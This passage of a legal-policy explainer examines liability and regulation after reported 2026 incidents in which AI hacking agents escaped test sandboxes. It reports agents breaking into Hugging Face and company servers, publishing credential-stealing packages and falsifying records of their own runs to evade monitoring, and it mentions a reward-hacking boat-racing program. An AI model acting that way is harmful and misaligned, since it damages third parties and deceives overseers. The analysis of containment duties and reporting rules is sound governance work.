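If an escaped agent copies the accounting firm's client files, the firm is clearly their controller. Article 32 requires it to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the available technology and the cost. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were adequate. A regulator could therefore investigate the firm over the agent's break-in.

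Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the firm must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the clients. If the GDPR had applied to the organisations that learned of their intrusions only from Anthropic, their 72 hours would have begun when Anthropic told them, possibly more than three months after the intrusions.

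It is less clear whether the developer is a controller. The agent cannot be one, because the GDPR defines controllers as people, companies or other bodies. The developer did not choose to copy the client files, and could argue that it never decided why or how anyone would process them. But it set the agent's goal, gave it the tools and ran it on its own account. Once the developer finds the files in its logs and decides whether to keep them, it seems to be the only plausible controller.

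The GDPR comes closer than anti-hacking laws such as the CFAA to punishing a careless developer, if it applies at all and the developer is a controller. The Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority can fine a company for a negligent breach without showing that its managers knew about it. Running a hacking agent with an open route to the internet could well qualify as a negligent breach.

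It is doubtful that the GDPR would apply to a laboratory in California whose agent raids a database by mistake. The GDPR covers a foreign developer's data processing if it takes place in the context of an EU office's activities, or relates to offering services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour. The agent's mistake does not obviously meet any of these conditions. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, but it exists to serve European customers and would not bring every test in the United States under European law.

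Even if the GDPR applies, Article 32 protects the personal data that a company processes and imposes no general duty to keep an agent away from other people's machines. Article 33 was written for the organisation whose data has leaked. A developer that discovers its own agent has broken into someone else's system may have no duty under that article to report it to anyone, because the breach of security was the victim's. The duty to report does cover leaks from an AI company's own service, and the Garante fined OpenAI partly for failing to notify it of the March 2023 fault. That question also remains undecided after the ruling in Rome.

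### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and people's right to object. This would weaken one ground of Italy's 2023 ban, but only to a limited extent, because the Garante had already let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest.

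The Commission also wants to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. A developer might then argue that coded customer records in an agent's logs are not personal data when it holds them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject this change.

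Under the Omnibus, companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The extra day would make little difference where an agent's intrusion goes unnoticed for months. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still described the outcome of the Omnibus as not yet known.

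## Who pays when an AI system escapes and does damage?

A fine under the GDPR goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the accounting firm that has to repair the damage an agent did. To get its money back, the firm would have to sue the developer. The prospect of paying such claims also gives developers a financial reason to prevent escapes.

The American judge Learned Hand turned this reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his test, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose checking a sandbox for open routes costs $20,000, and skipping the check leaves a 1% chance of an escape that does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000, so skipping the check would be careless.

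A developer that considers only its own costs will also consider how likely it is to be sued. If only one victim in ten notices the intrusion, traces it and wins in court, the developer's expected bill falls to $10,000, and skipping the check becomes cheaper than doing it. This is realistic, since some victims of Anthropic's agents had noticed nothing.

### Negligence

A victim that cannot prove intent would normally sue in negligence. The victim must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

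American courts generally recognise a duty of care to anyone a person's conduct puts at risk of physical harm, but some first examine how foreseeable the harm was. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries from AI agents, argues that this most urgently needs reform. It proposes that courts use broad categories that favour claimants to decide whether a duty exists, and consider the detailed facts when they assess breach and causation. It also argues that a system's opacity should not excuse its developer, because developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability.

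Whether there was a breach depends on what a careful developer would have done. In a joint letter with other states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. OpenAI could answer that its agents got out through a software flaw that a check might have missed. That answer would have been stronger in May than on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, because by then its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal server.

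A simple check would have revealed that Anthropic's agents had an open connection. Anthropic could try to pass some of the blame to Irregular, its supplier. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta has blamed Irregular for a misconfiguration that gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test. A court can often divide responsibility among several defendants, and reduce the damages if the victim's own security was poor.

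The victim may not need to explain how the model works to prove fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, whose example is a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. That inference relies on the common knowledge that careful drivers stop at red lights. It is harder to make when a sandbox fails, because nobody yet knows how often carefully built sandboxes fail.

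Each published incident makes the next one more foreseeable. In July, OpenAI could argue that no AI agent was known to have left a test and attacked another company, but later defendants cannot. The law professor Ryan Calo makes this point in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, saying that proving someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". By 7 August, Scarcella and Merken (2026) could list cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

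The companies' reports also show other developers which precautions failed, and so raise the standard of care for the whole industry. But a company that publishes a candid report gives claimants evidence against itself, so its lawyers have a reason to advise it to publish less.

To prove causation, the victim has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Anthropic has more or less conceded this by saying that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. The harm must also be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. A break-in is an obvious risk of giving a hacking agent a route to the internet, so the victim would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the agents' message board or the particular passwords they stole.

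### When the loss is only financial

A claimant who proves all this can still fail if its loss is purely economic, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Courts usually refuse compensation for such loss in negligence because one accident can cost thousands of people money, and judges have struggled to find another way to limit liability.

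California's Supreme Court applied this rule to an escape of gas in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A storage facility near Los Angeles had leaked for about four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property.

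A hacked company is in a better position than those businesses because the agent entered its own machines. If the agent wiped a disk or crashed a server, the company can claim that the developer damaged its property or deprived it of its use. As under the CFAA, copying files probably does not count as damage. The bills for investigators, lawyers and new passwords look much like purely economic loss. (The CFAA does compensate victims for such costs, but only if they can prove intentional access.)

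Hugging Face could reasonably argue that rebuilding its compromised machines was a repair. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to a working machine that its owner can no longer trust. The accounting firm could probably claim for the day its server was down, but perhaps not for the cost of telling its clients that a stranger had copied their files. Independent Tribune also lists employees, customers and shareholders as possible claimants, but many of them would have only financial losses and would face the same obstacle.

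### Strict liability for things that escape

The law has long had stricter rules for some things that escape. In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had a reservoir built on his land. His contractors found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. As the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had hired competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords approved the rule that someone who keeps on his land anything likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The rule covers only unusual uses of land.

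Anthropic's tests were a little like this, with an outside supplier and an opening that nobody had closed. In ordinary negligence, a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but Rylands was held liable for his contractors' mistakes. His case would be little help to a hacked company in England today, because the House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that the rule protects only land and rights over land. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

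Keepers of wild animals are also strictly liable. If a tiger gets out and mauls someone, its keeper must pay, however good the cage was. American courts commonly hold a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the particular dog was unusually dangerous. A developer whose agents have already escaped once resembles the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. The developer may have even more warning than the dog's owner, because all copies of a model have the same weights, so one escape is evidence about all of them.

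American courts have developed the idea behind *Rylands* into a rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. A company that lost only data would have trouble showing physical harm.

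### Weil's argument

Gabriel Weil thinks courts should apply this last rule to the most advanced AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers do not know how to control such systems reliably, so they can take every established precaution and still impose a serious risk on others. Negligence law does not make them pay for the remaining risk.

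A negligence trial also tends to focus on whether the developer should have taken particular precautions, such as closing a port, and seldom on whether it should have run the system at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage even if it was careful. It therefore has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to abandon a test whose expected damage exceeds its value.

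Weil also notes that an employer would be liable for a break-in by its human staff. When an AI agent does the same thing, he writes in an article quoted by eNCA, "the law treats it very differently". According to LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, a court could not easily extend the employee rule to software, because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break.

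The difference gives companies an incentive to replace human security testers with agents, since doing so may reduce their liability for testing mistakes even if the agents are harder to supervise. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an internet forum post, proposes to remove the difference by treating whatever a model does as the act of the company deploying it. Under this proposal, where liability depends on intent, a court would look for that intent in the AI system. The post argues that a company that pays regardless of fault will spend money on reducing harm rather than on paperwork that makes it look blameless.

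One objection to Weil is that the 2026 incidents are a poor fit for the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. The rule applies to activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, and Anthropic says proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. If so, negligence law already covers them. The objection is weaker in OpenAI's case, because its agents got out again one day after it repaired its systems and resumed testing, though a court might conclude that the repairs were inadequate.

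AI is also in very common use, so a court would have to define the dangerous activity more narrowly, perhaps as testing hacking agents with their safeguards off, which seems workable. Making developers pay for all the harm may lead them to do too little useful research, because they receive only part of the benefit when, for example, a medical discovery helps people who never pay for the model. That is a reason to subsidise the research, but it is hard to see why Hugging Face should provide the subsidy.

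### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code). The state has not adopted strict liability for AI.

Courts might have rejected that argument anyway. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an example Dickinson Wright gives, the airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answers, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. AB 316 removes any doubt in California and prevents a developer from arguing that an agent's decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation.

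A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The victim of an escaped agent must therefore prove carelessness, as before.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closer to strict liability. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

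However, Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings). An insurer that has taken over a person's claim can also sue, as can someone acting on the person's behalf. Article 6 limits the kinds of damage that can be compensated. If a defective agent broke into other people's systems, the results would be as follows.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A company has to rebuild its servers | No: the victim is not a human being, and the Directive excludes property used only for work |
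| A hospital system crashes and a patient is injured | Yes |
| Someone loses their private photographs for good | Yes, as destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| The agent copies someone's personal data but leaves the original intact | No: a breach of privacy alone does not count |
| A victim develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |

So neither Hugging Face nor an incorporated accounting firm could claim under the Directive. The firm's clients could not claim either if the agent had only copied their files. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence would normally protect the developer of an unreleased research model being tested in California, such as the one behind most of the July attack. The Directive therefore gives developers a reason to make the agents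 they sell safer, but little reason to build better sandboxes for tests.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hacked European company therefore depends on its own country's law of negligence or its equivalent.

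### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face has not tested any of these theories in court. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time" and called on lawmakers to consider a legal framework for this kind of risk. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, took data from them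 and introduced a "computer contaminant". The complaint cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents acted on their own.

California's computer-access statute lets the owner of an affected computer sue, but LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant sue over a breach of another statute if the claimant has itself lost money or property. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's claim that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives this part of the case some support.

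LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and seeks no damages. Such access is already illegal, but if the order were granted, a court could punish OpenAI for defying it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November, Dickinson Wright said the company was still fighting the suit and pointing to its published technical report and to a model it had held back for safety reasons.

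State governments have sued OpenAI as well. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October, mainly over ChatGPT's safety and its effects on children. Iowa added a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California sued over the escapes themselves on 16 November. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public), according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state counts at least 80 incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

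California is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, the penalty for the July attack alone would be $44 million. These penalties do not compensate the companies that the agents hacked.

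### Contracts with business customers

When a customer runs the agent, the developer can try to shift the cost to the customer by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a term only determines whether the provider or its customer bears the loss. A stranger whose server the agent enters has not agreed to it and can still sue the provider. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The July attack involved no customer to whom the provider could shift the loss.

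The terms weaken the incentive to contain agents already on sale. A customer can limit an agent's permissions but cannot retrain the model, so the cost falls on the party with less control over the agent's behaviour. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but the accounting firm probably could not.

### Damages that nobody can pay

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. That uncertainty makes insurance hard to price. An insurer that still sells a policy has a reason to inspect the developer's sandbox first and to charge more if the sandbox is bad. Weil proposes making such insurance compulsory for dangerous systems. But every policy has a maximum payout. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a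 common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion for an accident, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount.

A company cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance and plans a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, because it would be bankrupt after paying the first $50 billion. A $100 million precaution that removed this risk would be worth it for society but would lose the developer money. A developer could widen the gap by running its tests through a subsidiary with few assets.

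Weil would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If a small accident could easily have been one, he would let courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. In California, punitive damages normally require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and insurance cannot cover them, so the state would have to change its law.

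ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which could pay victims quickly without a trial. Such a fund would help the accounting firm, but it would encourage containment only if riskier developers had to pay more into it. It would also need enough money for the worst accidents, where the threat of damages gives developers the least reason to take care.

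## Which laws require developers to contain their AI systems?

A legislature can require precautions instead of relying on the threat of damages. The European Union has done this for the most capable general-purpose models, though its requirements are rather broadly worded. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to write down their precautions and report certain incidents.

### The European Union's AI Act

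The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk.

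Since August 2025 the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has required the providers of these models to:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator
- "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

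Article 55's duties to mitigate risks and provide cybersecurity can require containment measures, although the article never mentions a sandbox. Cybersecurity is usually aimed at intruders and containment at the agent itself, but some measures serve both purposes. For example, a limit on outgoing data hinders both a thief copying the model's weights and an agent sending files elsewhere.

The details are in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories, which include OpenAI, can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55. Other providers have to show this by some other adequate means.

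The Code lists loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, among the systemic risks that signatories must address. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

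The Code's security provisions treat a model that might copy out its own weights or sabotage its developer as an insider threat, like a disloyal employee. The listed countermeasures include sandboxes around models, though a signatory may substitute something equally effective. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring technical containment, but it is meant to protect the weights and the developer. A sandbox could keep the weights safe and still let an agent attack a third party over the internet. Protection against such attacks depends on the vaguer duty to mitigate systemic risks.

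### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that Governor Gavin Newsom signed after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

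These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models inside the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that they can include this report in the technical documentation they already release.

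SB 53 does not specify how good the precautions have to be. A developer that fails to isolate its test machines can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if its framework promised to isolate them, but it has broken no promise if the framework barely covers test machines.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also define large developers by revenue instead of computing power. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that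 the attorney general can enforce some of its duties.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. An audit is more useful than a published plan because someone other than the developer checks whether the precautions exist.

| Law | Containment measures | Plans, reports and audits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure; mitigation of systemic risks | Model evaluations; reports of serious incidents |
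| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Security measures, including sandboxes or an equivalent | A safety framework; a report on each model; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Only those the developer promises in its own framework | A safety framework; transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
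| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with audits from 2028 |

### Would the July attack have broken these laws?

OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's internal servers before the attack on Hugging Face, and of a research cluster a week after it. These break-ins are evidence of inadequate cybersecurity under Article 55, though a court would probably want more evidence than the break-ins themselves. The court would also have to decide whether those machines were part of "the physical infrastructure of the model". The harm to Hugging Face itself would fall under the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

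Whether OpenAI had to report the attack in Europe depends on the meaning of "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

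The Commission reads it more broadly. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as "(self-)exfiltration" of the weights. LawAI infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code similarly requires a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report is due five days after the developer learns of the breach, which in this case would have been 25 July. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these duties, and its reading fits the purpose of the rule.

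OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason.

In California, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds, three of which appear in full in the California Assembly's analysis of the bill:

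- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

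OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but there are no reports of injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception. Some agents falsified the records of their own runs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

The exception for evaluations should not have helped OpenAI. It covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which in the statute means deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. The exception makes sense when researchers tempt a model to deceive them, since they would otherwise have to report each time it did. OpenAI could reply that agents in a hacking test are supposed to get around controls, but that applied to the practice targets, not to OpenAI's own monitoring.

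The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to establish. Hundreds of agents jointly breaking into a company is fairly good evidence of an increased risk, but a developer could argue in good faith that stealing data from a model-hosting service falls far short of killing 50 people. LawAI also notes that it is not publicly known whether the internal model behind most of the attack exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If it did not, only GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack could count, and only if Sol exceeded the threshold.

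SB 53 arguably required OpenAI to file a report by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents, but OpenAI could have defended a decision not to file. OpenAI had already made a public disclosure on 21 July, so the loophole is more useful to a company that prefers not to disclose.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and OpenAI would have breached that duty only if its handling of the test contradicted a commitment in its framework. New York's law was not yet in force, but the amended version would have raised much the same questions, with a reporting deadline of 23 July. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the 72-hour limit as one of the main remaining differences from California's law. The June 2025 version would have fitted the attack better, because it counted unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failures of technical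 controls as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Illinois's audits were still more than a year away.

### The gap for testing and internal use

The EU AI Act has a larger gap. Paragraph 8 of its *Article 2* exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack.

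The paragraph ends with a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant to test its agents in a simulated environment. The limit would apply to a developer that deliberately sent an unreleased agent to real websites, but probably not to one whose agent got there by accident. The developer's purpose therefore matters here almost as much as it does under the CFAA.

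This defence would be weaker for Anthropic. Its agents had an open connection from the start, so it was arguably testing in real-world conditions without knowing it. Some of its tests may also have involved models already on sale, which the exclusion does not cover.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the EU AI Act can apply to models that a company uses only internally. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act covers an unreleased model that a developer gives its European staff as a coding assistant.

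However, the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo thinks this second exemption is narrow, and compares it with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On his reading, studying a small model that researchers have trained to misbehave would qualify, but using a powerful model to improve the training of the next commercial one would not. He accepts that the question remains open, and his argument is weaker for a model being tested in California than for one being used in an office in Dublin.

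OpenAI's case is easier only because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while the attack was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything. The Act is therefore weakest for models that a company never plans to sell, even though they are no less dangerous to other people's servers.

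SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but only through documentation requirements. The developer's framework must address internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments. These summaries cover only the assessments the developer has chosen to make, so it can limit what it discloses by doing less assessment.

California may close some of these gaps. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the proposals included independent inspectors inside the companies and a definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face attack. The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is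 getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

LawAI has recommended requiring developers to report whenever a model circumvents its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is hurt. An engineer can recognise these events in a log, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. LawAI would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which addresses the long delays before Anthropic discovered its own incidents, and would let the state compel records and testimony. Reports currently need only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether internal use was involved. New York will require the same four items, according to IRMI.

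### Rules that rely on a poor proxy

Legislators usually cannot write their real purpose into a rule, so they use something easier to measure. "Speed limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", although some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by LawAI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule that fails because its proxy (the measurable stand-in) does not match its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would try to win. The program instead scored more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

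A poor proxy can cover too much, or it can cover too little and leave a loophole. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". LawAI recounts that the Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it did not count as being in orbit.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a proxy for how dangerous the model could be, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a model below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 53 may soon do what only a model above it could do when the law passed. A developer could also deliberately stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, harmless models will cross it.

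The United States repeatedly raised the threshold in its export controls on supercomputers because ordinary computers kept improving. In 1991 the controls covered machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold could work. The controls nevertheless remained in a similar form until 2006.

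*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and letting an agency update it quickly. The AI Act does some of this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. LawAI suggests a simpler change for California, which would require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models (broadly capable models that others can build on), however much computing went into them. That would not cover a small company with an efficient but dangerous model.

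Computing power gets most of the attention, but the other proxies did more to weaken these laws in July. "Death or bodily injury" is a proxy for the seriousness of an escape, but it misses escapes that hurt nobody. "Placed on the market" is a proxy for exposure to the public. It works for products that cannot leave the factory by themselves, but an AI system could escape before it is placed on the market.

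### What standard a statute can set

Alfonseca and colleagues give a mathematical reason why no general method could guarantee that an AI system cannot escape and do harm. Developers would therefore have no general way to comply with a law that dropped the proxies and required that guarantee.

No containment procedure can stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. Such a procedure would have to determine correctly, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. It could then also be used to determine whether any given program, T, ever finishes. This would only require checking a second program that runs T harmlessly and then does something harmful if T finishes, because the second program causes harm exactly when T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program finishes, so the containment procedure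 cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it covers all possible programs, and a developer has to contain only the one it is running. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but a regulator might accept that.

A barrier can work without anyone predicting what the program will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send a file over the internet, whatever it is running, and a timer that cuts the power after an hour works whether or not the program would have finished. Engineers might still build the barrier incorrectly, but they can gather evidence about whether they have. They have proved mathematically that seL4, a small operating-system core, keeps programs apart as specified, assuming the hardware works correctly.

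A statute can therefore require reasonable care, or particular measures for a particular system, without demanding the impossible. The law already takes this approach to computer viruses. Fred Cohen, an early virus researcher, showed in the 1980s that no program can detect every virus, but the EU's NIS2 Directive still requires organisations to take proportionate security measures.

A general standard such as "adequate" or "reasonable" can keep up with new technology, but a developer may not know what it means until a regulator or court decides. A specific rule is easier to follow, and compliance is easier to check, but it can miss problems. For example, a rule to "check every route to the internet before testing a hacking agent" would have dealt with Anthropic's incidents but perhaps not OpenAI's. A sensible law would require a few specific measures and reasonable care beyond them.

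### How biosafety law does it

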